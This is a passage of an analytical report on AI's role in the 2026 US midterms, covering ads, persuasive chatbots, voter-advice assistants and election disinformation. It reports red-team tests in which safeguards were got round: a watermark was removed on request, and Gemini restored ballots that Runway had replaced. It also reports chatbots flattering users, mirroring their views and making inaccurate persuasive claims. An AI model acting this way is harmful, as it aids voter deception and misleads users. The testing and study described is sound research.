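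AI ads could most plausibly have worked as intended in races that Republicans narrowly won. Ashley Moody held Florida's Senate seat with 50.86 per cent of the vote. To have decided the race, AI ads would have had to add at least 0.86 points to her share. If they reached 60 per cent of voters, they would have had to shift the vote among those who saw them by at least 1.4 points, nearly three times the effect in the example. That would be a strong result for an ad, but it is possible, since some of the ads from 2016 may have been several times as effective as the average. The required shift is almost the same for Julia Letlow, who won in Louisiana with 50.88 per cent.

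House races are smaller, so fewer votes can change the result. In a district where 300,000 people vote, 0.6 percentage points is 1,800 votes, and in most election years at least a few House seats are decided by less than that.

Ordinary polls can't detect effects this small. One September poll on Michigan's state legislative elections had 600 likely voters and a margin of error of 4 points on each party's share. The error on the gap between the parties is about twice as large. A pollster would need about 107,000 respondents to measure a candidate's share to within 0.3 points, and that accounts only for random sampling error. Polls can also be wrong because some kinds of people are less willing to answer.

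An experiment would need even more people. A simple trial would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 points between people who saw an ad and people who did not. Asking participants beforehand how they plan to vote reduces this number, perhaps by a lot, but Coppock and colleagues had 34,000 participants in total across their 59 experiments.

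The real effect may be smaller than in the example, because viewers may forget the ad before they vote and the target may win some of them back with a reply like Talarico's. The example also covers only one ad. Some candidates faced several, and the combined effect might be more than 0.5 points, though a tenth similar ad would probably do much less than the first.

### "No evidence" and "no effect"

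A headline that AI did not sway voters could stand for any of three findings:

- **No evidence of an effect:** nobody has found one. This is true of every effect that nobody has looked for.
- **Evidence of a small effect:** somebody has measured it precisely enough to rule out a large one. A study might estimate a shift of 0.2 points, with a plausible range from −0.1 to 0.5.
- **No effect:** the ads changed no votes at all. Researchers can't prove this, because even the best study leaves some range around zero.

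A weak study might also estimate an effect of 0.2 points, but with a plausible range from −5 to 5. The ad may then have been useless or one of the most effective ever made. A journalist could accurately report that either study found "no significant effect", but only the precise one provides much evidence about the ad.

There is no evidence that the AI-generated ads of 2026 swayed voters. The evidence of small effects comes from ordinary ads in earlier elections. It is reasonable to expect AI-generated ads to have similarly small effects, since they ran in the same commercial breaks and often made the same accusations, but nobody has yet checked.

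There is still a good case for CNA's headline that doesn't depend on who won. Ads of every kind change few votes in general elections, and AI-generated ads accounted for only about 1.6 per cent of political ad spending. To sway elections across the country, they would have had to be many times more persuasive than conventional ads, and no experiment so far suggests that they were. Many people also had reasons to look for such an effect, which would have given journalists a big story and losing candidates an excuse. A month after the vote, none of them seems to have made a convincing case for one.

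One reason to doubt the headline is that it appeared on 12 November, before anyone had had time to do a serious study. Reporters and campaign managers could not have noticed an effect of a few tenths of a point. The national share of spending is also weak evidence about any one race, and it leaves out videos that people shared for free. A few unusually effective ads could have mattered in small races that got little attention.

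On balance, the headline is right about the midterms as a whole. Republicans used most of the AI and lost control of Congress, so their ads did not win them the election. A backlash could explain the loss of nine Senate seats only if it were far larger than anything researchers have measured. The evidence is much weaker for the broader claim that voters were not swayed. Some probably were, as they would be by any $187 million of advertising, but nobody knows whether enough were swayed to decide a close race.

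### What it would take to find out

The most practical study would compare neighbouring counties that receive different television ads. American stations broadcast to regions called media markets, whose borders often separate counties with similar voters. If a sponsor ran an AI-generated ad in only one of two neighbouring markets, researchers could compare how the counties on each side of the border voted, after allowing for how they had voted before.

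Researchers would have to separate the effect of the AI ads from that of everything else the sponsor was doing. A market that received many AI ads probably also received many ordinary ones from the same group, so they should compare places with similar amounts of advertising but different shares of AI ads. News coverage and social media would make the effect harder to measure, because people can see an ad there even if it never ran on television in their county.

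The small size of the likely effect is an even bigger obstacle. If results in neighbouring counties differ for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 3 points, researchers would need about 780 pairs of counties to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 0.3-point shift in vote share. Texas has 254 counties. A study of one state could therefore find a large effect, or make one look unlikely, but finding a small one would require a national study.

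Online ads will be hard to study on this scale until platforms mark AI use in the data that researchers can download. CSMaP's researchers asked for a yes-or-no field.

A sponsor could get a clearer answer by randomly choosing which areas see an AI-generated ad, as Coppock, Green and Porter did with digital ads, and then comparing precinct results. Choosing at random would keep other differences between the areas from systematically skewing the comparison. But the sponsor would have to withhold an ad it believed in from some of the voters it wanted to reach, and few campaigns in a close race would agree to that.

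## Chatbots that persuade voters or advise them

CNA's headline left out chatbots. Campaigns use some chatbots to argue for a candidate, and voters ask general assistants, such as ChatGPT or Claude, about the candidates on their ballot. General assistants aren't deployed on behalf of any candidate, but they may give wrong answers, and campaigns can try to influence those answers.

In April, Thomas Edsall warned that AI might "subvert the process of deliberation". The studies he cited are much stronger evidence than anything published on deepfake ads, because they tested recent models on thousands of people and some used real candidates.

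### Conversations about real candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) reports experiments run around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants had a written conversation of three to five rounds with a language model that argued for one of the top two candidates, chosen at random. A fourth experiment tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs.

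More than 2,000 Americans took part, split roughly evenly between the parties. According to The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*, the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris won over one in 21 people who had not supported her, and the one arguing for Donald Trump won over one in 35 who had not supported him. In Canada and Poland, about one participant in ten said they would change their vote. American opinions of Trump and Harris were probably harder to change because people had held them for longer.

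These rates aren't directly comparable with the 0.7 points that Coppock and colleagues found for an average ad in 2016, because that average included people who already supported the candidate. If about half of the Americans in the chatbot experiment did not already support the chatbot's candidate, the conversations shifted the whole group by roughly 2.4 points towards Harris or 1.4 towards Trump. That is two to three times the effect of an ad, although 20 out of 21 people who talked to the more successful chatbot did not switch. Lin and colleagues also describe their effects as larger than those of typical video ads.

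About a third of the effect remained more than a month later. A conversation in early October would therefore have lost most of its effect by a November election, while one the day before the vote would have kept nearly all of it.

Vargiu and Nai (2025) pointed out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary for *Nature*, that the chatbots also got facts wrong, and more often when they argued for right-wing positions. This happened even though the researchers testing the models had told them to stay truthful.

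### Why some chatbots persuade better than others

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested what makes a chatbot more persuasive. The study, later published in *Science*, is the largest of its kind, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at the end.

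The shift averaged 9.4 points. That is not the percentage of people who changed sides, since someone who moves from 30 to 39 still disagrees. The statements were also about policies, and many people have weaker opinions about those than about a presidential candidate.

The experiments varied several things at once, so Hackenburg and colleagues could compare how much each one added:

| Change | Added persuasive effect, in points |
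|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message by the same model | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of one from August 2024 | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

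As the last row shows, no method of personalisation added more than a point, though many people had expected AI to be dangerous because it could adapt an argument to each voter. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than facts. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Many of those claims were wrong. Of 466,769 claims checked, 81 per cent were rated accurate, but accuracy fell when the models tried harder to persuade with information. For the newer GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate.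 That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the study's average conversation.

When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Rand, who worked on both papers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A model that has to produce 22 claims in nine minutes apparently runs out of accurate ones. A campaign could therefore mislead voters without intending to, just by asking its chatbot for plenty of evidence.

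*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, which is some evidence that conversation has no special advantage. But a smaller study can easily miss a three-point difference, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that difference with two models. Since then, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has reported that AI was more persuasive in a comparison with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The warning was therefore right about what the technology can do.

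### Paid participants and voters with other things to do

The British participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They could collect their fee after two turns of conversation, but they stayed for an average of seven, or about nine minutes. People evidently find arguing about politics with a chatbot interesting once they have started. But these participants had already sat down to do a paid task, so the experiment can't show how many of them would have started a conversation because a campaign texted them.

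For a chatbot that contacts voters, the number of votes it changes is roughly:

people contacted × share who have a conversation × share of conversations that change a vote

Experiments are designed so that close to 100 per cent of participants have the conversation with the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may not do so outside an experiment, and call this perhaps the most important limit on what AI persuasion can do in practice. Long conversations full of information persuade best, but they are also the hardest to get people to have.

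The participants in the *Nature* experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). This could have made them more resistant than a voter who thinks a volunteer is texting them. But a campaign's chatbot is openly on one side, and that could also make voters resist it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions over three rounds, and it was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased.

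### What campaigns deployed in 2026

Campaigns were already using chatbots in the 2024 cycle. Three presidential candidates, Francis Suarez, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., offered voters chatbot versions of themselves, and Shamaine Daniels, who was running for the US House in Pennsylvania, used a synthetic caller. According to the Social Science Research Council review, all four got plenty of press coverage but none won.

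In 2026 the use of chatbots spread to text messages. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reported in July that a person usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. Convos, one of the companies selling this service, had worked with ten campaigns in its first year and was about halfway to its goal of more than 100 in 2026. California and North Dakota required campaigns to tell voters in the first message that they were talking to a machine.

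Two companies have given figures for their reach. In Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, a Democratic-aligned group hired Convos to message more than a million voters, and over 10,000 conversations followed in less than three weeks, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. Vector Political told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts by July and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. That is about one conversation per hundred voters for Convos and per hundred texts for Vector. Vector also estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of people reply and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts. By that estimate, between one in 200 and one in 50 recipients has a conversation as long as those in the experiments.

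If all 10,000 Wisconsin conversations were with people who did not already support Chris Taylor, the candidate Convos was promoting, and the chatbot won over one in 21 of them, Taylor would have gained about 480 votes. At the rate in Canada and Poland, the gain would have been about 1,000 votes, from a million people contacted. The real gain was probably smaller than either estimate, because people who like a candidate are more likely to reply. KSL described Convos as having helped, but Taylor won by a large margin, so the chatbot could hardly have made the difference.

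In a House district with 300,000 voters, texting every voter would start about 3,000 conversations with the chatbot and, if one in 21 changed a vote, change about 140 votes. An average ad from 2016 that reached half the district would change about 1,000. The chatbot is several times as persuasive per person, but far fewer people would talk to it than would see the ad. The campaign might also lose goodwill among the other 297,000 voters. One Cleveland voter who received up to five political texts a day told NPR they made her "super, super annoyed".

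The companies' figures are more likely to be too high than too low, because they want to sell their product. But the total across all campaigns is unknown, because most clients don't want to go public. At the end of October, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) still described campaigns as experimenting, "sometimes" to persuade. Covert operators who pose as ordinary people on social media would not publish any figures.

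Edsall's warning was partly right. Campaigns in more than a handful of races used chatbots of a kind that can change minds. The known deployments were much too small to subvert voters' deliberation on a large scale, though nobody seems to have compared the votes of people who were texted with those of people who weren't. A campaign could easily do this by not texting a random tenth of its list.

### Voters who went looking for advice

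General assistants such as ChatGPT may matter more than campaign chatbots, even though nobody has instructed them to push a candidate, because voters start the conversation themselves when they ask about something like the school board. Campaign texts fail to get voters to do this.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, collected several stories of voters who consulted chatbots. Mia Taylor, a Democrat in Los Angeles, photographed a ballot with dozens of local contests and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined at first, as its developer Anthropic has trained it to do. After Taylor asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic options, Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass, to stop Spencer Pratt. Rikki Powers, a Baltimore voter, spent one hour on research, compared with about 20 before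 the previous election.

Surveys disagree on how many people did this, partly because they asked about different things. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reported that 15 per cent of 1,892 registered voters polled in May planned to seek political information from chatbots. In the political consultants' survey cited by Xinhua, one in five planned to research a race with AI. That survey's figure for AI search summaries was higher, at two in five, but this may be because Google shows the summaries whether or not anybody asks for them.

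The National Conference on Citizenship found that two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information. This is hard to reconcile with an estimate from the marketing company Evertune, reported in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*, that chatbots receive 650,000 prompts about politics a week. Two in five American adults is more than 100 million people, while 650,000 prompts a week is about 34 million a year, or one for every three of those people. Either Evertune's estimate is far too low, or many respondents were thinking of AI summaries in search results, or use rose steeply close to the election. These numbers are too uncertain to rely on heavily.

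### How often the answers were wrong

In May, The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* warned that the models "cannot reliably answer" questions about how and where to vote. Two tests suggest that their reliability depended heavily on the question.

States United, an organisation that works with state officials on elections, reported more reassuring results in *How Well Do AI Platforms Answer Voter Questions?* It tested AI platforms twice on common questions about registration, deadlines, mail voting and candidates. In September and October 2025, 8.2 per cent of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9 per cent of Google AI's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, none of 402 responses did.

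Some of this improvement occurred only because Google replaced many of its written answers on elections with bare lists of links during the second round, and such lists can't contain a wrong deadline. At least 79 of the 402 responses were lists of links. The improvement in ChatGPT is more convincing because it kept writing full answers.

ChatGPT also gave an incomplete list of candidates in 89 per cent of its answers about races for governor. States United blamed these gaps mostly on Arizona, where candidates were still filing. A missing name can do more damage than a wrong fact because the voter has no reason to look for it. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in only 39 per cent of all its responses.

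Shortly before the election, *The Washington Post* gave six popular chatbots addresses in every American county and asked for a guide to all the races and candidates there (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). The *Post* examined more than 3,000 guides and found frequent errors. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude wrongly listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. In 48 per cent of cases the chatbots failed to say which congressional district the address was in.

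*ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) described this as getting basic information wrong at rates of up to 48 per cent, but failing to name a district differs from naming the wrong one. The test also used roughly one guide per county, so a county of 2,000 people counted about as much as Los Angeles, and chatbots probably have less information about the smaller county.

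Despite those reservations, the *Post*'s task was closer to what Taylor and Powers wanted than a question about a registration deadline would be. To make a voter guide, a chatbot has to match an address to several overlapping districts and find every candidate in each. A mistake about one district can make a whole section of the guide wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic had both arranged for trusted organisations to supply election information, but this did not prevent the errors.

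Not all of them would have cost anyone a vote. A Missourian looking for the imaginary Senate race would have found out at the polling place. Errors about deadlines, eligibility or where to vote are more serious, and rules on these differ between states and often between counties, as ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out. (Chatbots that produce election falsehoods on request, which the Brennan Center tested, are a separate problem.)

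Chatbot advice should be compared with what voters would have done without it. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that most people won't spend hours in the county clerk's office. A year earlier, Velez would have recommended an ordinary internet search over a chatbot, but chatbots had since become more accurate.

Chatbots built on checked information did well in experiments in 2024. Ash, Galletta and Opocher's *BallotBot* gave Californians either the official voter guide or a chatbot with access to it. Those with the chatbot were 18 per cent more accurate on detailed questions about ballot measures and 10 per cent faster. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes another experiment, with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used an AI guide based on data from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia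 of American politics, were better at choosing candidates who matched their policy preferences than those who used their usual sources. So the weakness of general chatbots in 2026 came at least partly from the information they found on the open web.

### Campaigning for the chatbot's attention

Candidates can also use that weakness to their advantage. Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running for the Missouri legislature, found that ChatGPT and Gemini had only basic information about his candidacy and nothing on his plans for small businesses. He published a page of questions and answers on his website, and the chatbots began to use it, according to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026).

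Run for Something, a progressive group that recruits candidates for state and local office, endorsed Lloyd. In June its political arm launched CampSight, a tool for checking and changing what chatbots tell voters about a candidate. According to Run for Something Action's *CampSight*, the tool questions the main chatbots in ordinary browser sessions, because answers from the developers' programming interfaces can differ from what voters see. It can pose as different kinds of voter, such as a single mother who cares about child care. It then compares the answers with the candidate's own website and suggests what to publish or rewrite. By the launch it had analysed more than 300,000 conversations, according to Run for Something (2026).

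Jordan Haines, who leads the team behind it, claimed in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over the answers. This may be true for candidates like Lloyd, about whom there was almost nothing to find, but it seems much less true for famous ones. Tom Steyer spent more than $200 million on the primary for governor of California and finished third. NOTUS reported on a CampSight case study that found chatbots ranked him sixth on working-class affordability, the cost of living and education funding, often citing Reddit threads. The case study presented these answers as a factor in his defeat, but it had no way of showing that. The chatbots may just have repeated doubts that Californians already had.

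On the Republican side, the Center for Campaign Innovation published research on how models answer questions about candidates and which sources they cite most. Its director, Eric Wilson, told *The Atlantic*, "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," a remark Xinhua quoted. Around the time CampSight launched, NOTUS looked for a conservative equivalent and found none.

These groups and companies generally advise publishing clear text on specific issues, under headings that resemble the questions voters ask. Evertune found that chatbots repeatedly used Jon Ossoff's issue pages in Georgia because the pages were detailed and clearly labelled. In New Jersey, Google's AI answered a question about the Republican Jack Ciattarelli's health policy without citing his pages. It drew partly on two organisations that had endorsed his opponent, according to Campaigns & Elections' *The ‘Do My Own Research’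 Voter Has a New Research Assistant*.

There are limits to how far a campaign can influence chatbots' answers by rewriting its own website, because chatbots also use news coverage that the campaign can't rewrite. About 86 per cent of the sources ChatGPT used for questions on the midterms were independent sites, mainly news outlets, compared with 41 per cent across all the questions that Evertune tested in July. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* takes the difference as a sign that developers had steered their models towards trusted sources on elections.

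Nobody has published good evidence of how much control campaigns have over what chatbots say about candidates. Lloyd's example is a before-and-after comparison of one candidate, and chatbots can answer the same question differently from one day to the next. Run for Something planned to endorse nearly 400 candidates. It could have had a random half publish a page like Lloyd's and compared what the chatbots wrote about the two groups.

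Much of this activity improves the answers. Run for Something's co-founder Amanda Litman said that, for a while, chatbots asked about the Senate race in Mississippi left out the Democrat because there was no well-organised information to find. But the same methods would work for a candidate who publishes falsehoods. The *Post* traced many of the errors in its voter guides to websites with incorrect information that also seemed to be AI-made. Sam Stockwell's warning about poisoned chatbots is based on the same weakness, but websites can mislead chatbots through carelessness as well as malice, and the *Post*'s examples don't show that anyone planted the errors.

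### What the finding about ads leaves open

None of the 2026 tests of chatbots' answers measured votes. The *Nature* experiments measured how people intended to vote, and the *Post* and States United checked the answers but not what voters did with them. The BallotBot researchers came closer in 2024 by asking their participants after election day whether and how they had voted. Researchers could have done something similar in 2026. Outsiders otherwise have little data, because the companies own the records of what people asked. In August, Metaxa and Engler (2026) called for systematic monitoring of how AI systems affect politics.

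The case for small effects from AI-generated ads depends on decades of research on ordinary ads and on the 1.6 per cent share of spending that went to AI-generated ones. Neither applies to chatbots, which cost voters little or nothing and don't appear in any count of advertising. Researchers have also found larger effects from conversations than from ads. The effect of an ad seen in September has mostly worn off by November, but Powers filled in a ballot on the spot from Claude's summary.

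Chatbots also matter most in races with little advertising. Few people need help choosing between Talarico and Paxton, but many would like help choosing judges and school board members, in races that may have no party labels. In a hypothetical two-candidate school board race with 10,000 voters, if 15 per cent asked a chatbot and one in ten of those changed their choice because of it, 150 people would change their votes. If they all switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 300 votes, or 3 points.

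The 150 voters might not all move in the same direction. David Rand warned in The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI tends to mirror the user's own views, so a conservative and a liberal with the same ballot would probably get different suggestions. If 80 went one way and 70 the other, the margin would change by only 20 votes. Some of those voters might also have ended up with a candidate they really preferred. The bigger danger is an error that everybody receives, such as a candidate missing from every list, because its effects don't cancel out.

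Chatbots were still unreliable for complete voter guides in the last week of October, as The Next Web had warned. Its warning did not hold for routine questions about voting, at least in the three states that States United tested in early 2026. We cannot tell whether wrong answers kept anyone from voting or changed the result of a small race.

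## False claims about voting, and foreign operations

Researchers and officials warned of deliberate deception about the election itself, as well as chatbot errors such as wrong deadlines, which are usually accidental. They expected people to use AI to invent evidence of fraud, give voters false instructions about voting, and imitate officials or government agencies.

All of these had happened before. The fake Biden call of January 2024 was the first known use of voice cloning at significant scale to deter American voters, according to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024). On 4 and 5 November 2024, X accounts that had never posted before published fake FBI videos alleging rigged votes, destroyed ballots and dead voters, according to the Abundance Institute's *Part V*. During the 2025 elections, Utah's lieutenant governor, Deirdre Henderson, warned voters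 about an AI-generated image of fake results posted before the polls closed, Route Fifty reported.

False voting instructions, such as a fake notice that a polling place has moved, only have to fool people until the polls close. Invented evidence of fraud can circulate for years and mainly affects whether people accept the result. In *The Vote, the Truth & the AI*, a short guide from the University of Michigan, Pelaez (2026) counts any use of AI that misleads or intimidates voters as voter suppression. Pelaez expects such suppression to affect the same communities that earlier campaigns targeted.

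### Where the warnings came from

In an article published on the website Just Security on 18 September, Norden and Harris warned about weak safeguards and set out what companies, lawmakers and civil society should do before November. The Fulcrum republished it on 4 October under a more alarming title, *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026).

Election officials had similar worries, mainly about whether AI produces accurate material about elections and whether AI-generated content undermines public trust in them. This comes from survey data that the political scientist Lia Merivaki presented at a Georgetown University meeting a few days before the vote, described in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026).

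An earlier warning concerned websites that might imitate official ones. In January the security company Check Point found about 1,300 newly registered domains containing "election" and 2,957 containing "vote", according to PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026). But candidates and genuine voter groups register names like these too, so the totals don't show how many were suspicious.

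Several of the best-known warnings share a source, the Brennan Center. Lawrence Norden is a vice president there, Ahmed based the October warning on tests the centre had run, and Xinhua also quoted the centre. These warnings therefore don't independently confirm one another, and their credibility depends heavily on how good the tests were.

### The Brennan Center's tests

In a study run between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center first tested whether six chatbots would endorse false claims about elections. Bode and Groome list them as Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT-4o, Sonar, Grok and DeepSeek. The researchers posed as users who deny election results, drawing on the biographies and social media feeds of people with similar views. They asked about rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud and voting by noncitizens, and pressed any chatbot that disagreed. None of the chatbots endorsed any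 of the conspiracy theories.

In an August interview, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Norden said that the chatbots often praised users' patriotism and sympathised with their suspicions, but still gave them the facts. The factual answers surprised Norden, who had expected the chatbots to flatter users and come to agree with them.

The details were less reliable. A third of the responses had a factual error, a third had a broken link or misleading citation, and half had at least one of these problems. Claude, for example, correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

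These were old conspiracy theories, and the chatbots could draw on years of articles debunking them, so the test did not show how they would handle a new accusation. Norden expected this limitation to matter less than it might seem, because new allegations about elections usually repeat familiar themes. Brouard and Harper (2026) likewise observed in *Anticipating Election Misinformation in the 2026 Midterms* that election misinformation often follows the same pattern every cycle.

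The researchers then tried to produce false evidence. All the chatbots they asked gave advice on how to make it convincing. When the researchers requested a hundred prompts that anyone could paste into an image generator, most of the chatbots refused because this would help spread deceptive material, but Grok wrote them. Every image, video or audio tool the researchers tried produced some convincing fakes, including a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters, and a raid on a voter registration drive.

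Some refusals were easy to get around. One version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a "FICTIONAL/SAMPLE" watermark, but a faster version removed the watermark on request. Runway, a video and image generator, showed someone tampering with mail but replaced the requested ballots with ordinary letters. The researchers then uploaded the result to Gemini, which put the ballots back.

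Finally, the researchers showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most chatbots got this wrong, even with images they had made themselves. Some attributed the images to real events or real photographers. A voter who asked a chatbot about a suspicious picture could therefore have become more convinced that it was genuine.

A California law that took effect on 2 August requires AI companies to put digital labels in the images their tools generate, but each company can use a format that other companies' tools cannot read. Most chatbots in a follow-up test did not check for the labels, according to *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026).

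In October the centre repeated its image tests on six generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, reported that only OpenAI had made real safety improvements. ChatGPT now responded to prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Gemini and Meta AI had become worse. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text.

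The title of Ahmed and Doyle's article overstates these results. A missing watermark makes a fake more useful to a deceiver, but Gemini would already make the fake in the spring. The clearest sign that any tool complied more readily is one image from Meta AI, while ChatGPT improved greatly. A fairer conclusion is that most of the tools complied very readily in October, about as they had before.

### Making a fake is not spreading it

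None of these tests shows that voters saw such fakes. As with the attack ads, a convincing picture has to reach voters before it can deceive them.

The 2024 election shows that AI tools' ability to produce disinformation does not reliably predict how falsehoods will spread. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* reported that Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator had produced election disinformation in 41 per cent of tests. Yet falsehoods about voting that year spread mostly without AI. Donald Trump needed no AI to claim repeatedly, in speeches and posts, that people were bringing illegal immigrants into the country to vote. By October, more than half of Americans said they were concerned about noncitizens voting, PolitiFact reported.

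Convincing pictures probably add little to stories that people already want to believe, but AI could help those stories get past content moderation. Frances Haugen told Xinhua that people can change a post slightly each time until some versions get through, and AI makes those versions very easy to produce.

The argument about demand is also weaker for false voting instructions. People may seek out stories about fraud because they dislike the other party, but they don't need a political motive to believe that their polling place has moved. A well-made message that appears to come from the county clerk could fool voters who would dismiss a fake picture of ballots in a dumpster.

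### What circulated before the vote

NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods and sells its data to technology firms and others, kept a running count of false claims about the midterms in its *2026 Elections Misinformation Tracker*. By 19 October it had confirmed 382 appearances of 27 false claims on 12 platforms, according to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026). A week later the totals were 432 appearances and 32 claims, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

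NewsGuard found five new false claims in a week when early voting was under way, which is not many. But its tally includes only the claims its staff found, and it doesn't show how many people saw them. NewsGuard did not describe all 32 claims as AI-made, and they concerned the midterms in general, not just voting. The tally also dates from eight days before the vote, and many false claims of fraud appear on election day or while votes are being counted.

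X hosted about 210 of the 382 appearances, and 14 of the 27 claims originated in an X post. The platform seems to have done little to correct these claims. NewsGuard found that 93.1 per cent of false midterm claims had no Community Note, a correction that X users write and rate. That percentage may refer to individual posts, since no whole number of claims out of 27 gives 93.1 per cent.

According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, the company prohibited people from using its products to mass-produce messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. It also gave the federal Election Assistance Commission and state election authorities free access to special models for finding weaknesses in their systems. But at the Georgetown meeting, Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology described a large gap in communication between AI companies and election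 officials. Even officials with access to AI tools sometimes lacked the skills or time to use them well.

No AI-made falsehood about when or how to vote seems to have become a national story around 3 November, the way the fake Biden call did in 2024. Reporters, election offices and monitoring companies were looking for one, and would probably have found any public fake that reached hundreds of thousands of voters. By the rules set out earlier, the warning of large-scale deception about voting did not come true.

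Smaller deceptions fall under "cannot be told". Monitors can search public posts, but not text messages, phone calls or private chat groups. Someone could have used a cloned voice to call 300 people in one county and kept some of them at home without any researcher hearing about it. The risk may have been greater for Spanish speakers, since chatbots also gave less accurate answers about voting rules in Spanish, according to tests by Kevin Greene of Princeton that Bode and Groome describe.

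### A Russian video about Talarico

The clearest foreign operation against a midterm candidate targeted James Talarico. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that falsely accused him of misconduct appeared on X. It was probably AI-generated. The network analysis company Graphika and other independent researchers connected it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblower videos. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that more than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it.

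That is a large audience for one fake, but it probably included many people who could not vote in Texas. Even if every viewer had been a different Texas voter, they would have made up only about 9 per cent of the people who voted for Talarico or Ken Paxton.

Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim, and AI Overview cited sources that did not mention it. Google and Microsoft had both announced election safeguards in September. Jessica Brandt, the former intelligence official, blamed a "data void", a period in which a claim is online but reliable reporting about it is not yet.

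The Brennan Center's first test had not covered this situation. The same kind of chatbot that rejected every old story about rigged machines could repeat a new lie about a candidate, because nobody had yet published a rebuttal for it to find. A false report of a closed polling place or a failed voting machine would also be new, and voters would have only a few hours to check it.

Brandt's warning that chatbots could lend credibility to influence operations was partly borne out. NewsGuard documented that they repeated the claim, but it is unknown how many voters asked about it. Brandt wrote that the chatbots helped the claim reach a much broader audience than any social media meme could, and there is little evidence for that. Only 8 per cent of American adults told Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, according to Bode and Groome, and few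 of them can have asked about this accusation while the chatbots were still getting it wrong. (Google's AI Overview may have reached more people, because it appears in ordinary search results.)

It is also unclear whether AI made Storm-1516 more effective. In 2024, the group spread a similar accusation against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice president. Brandt said the group had been "remarkably quiet" before the Talarico video.

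### OpenAI's report of 8 October

Less than four weeks before the vote, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two operations whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. OpenAI called the Russian one "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines".

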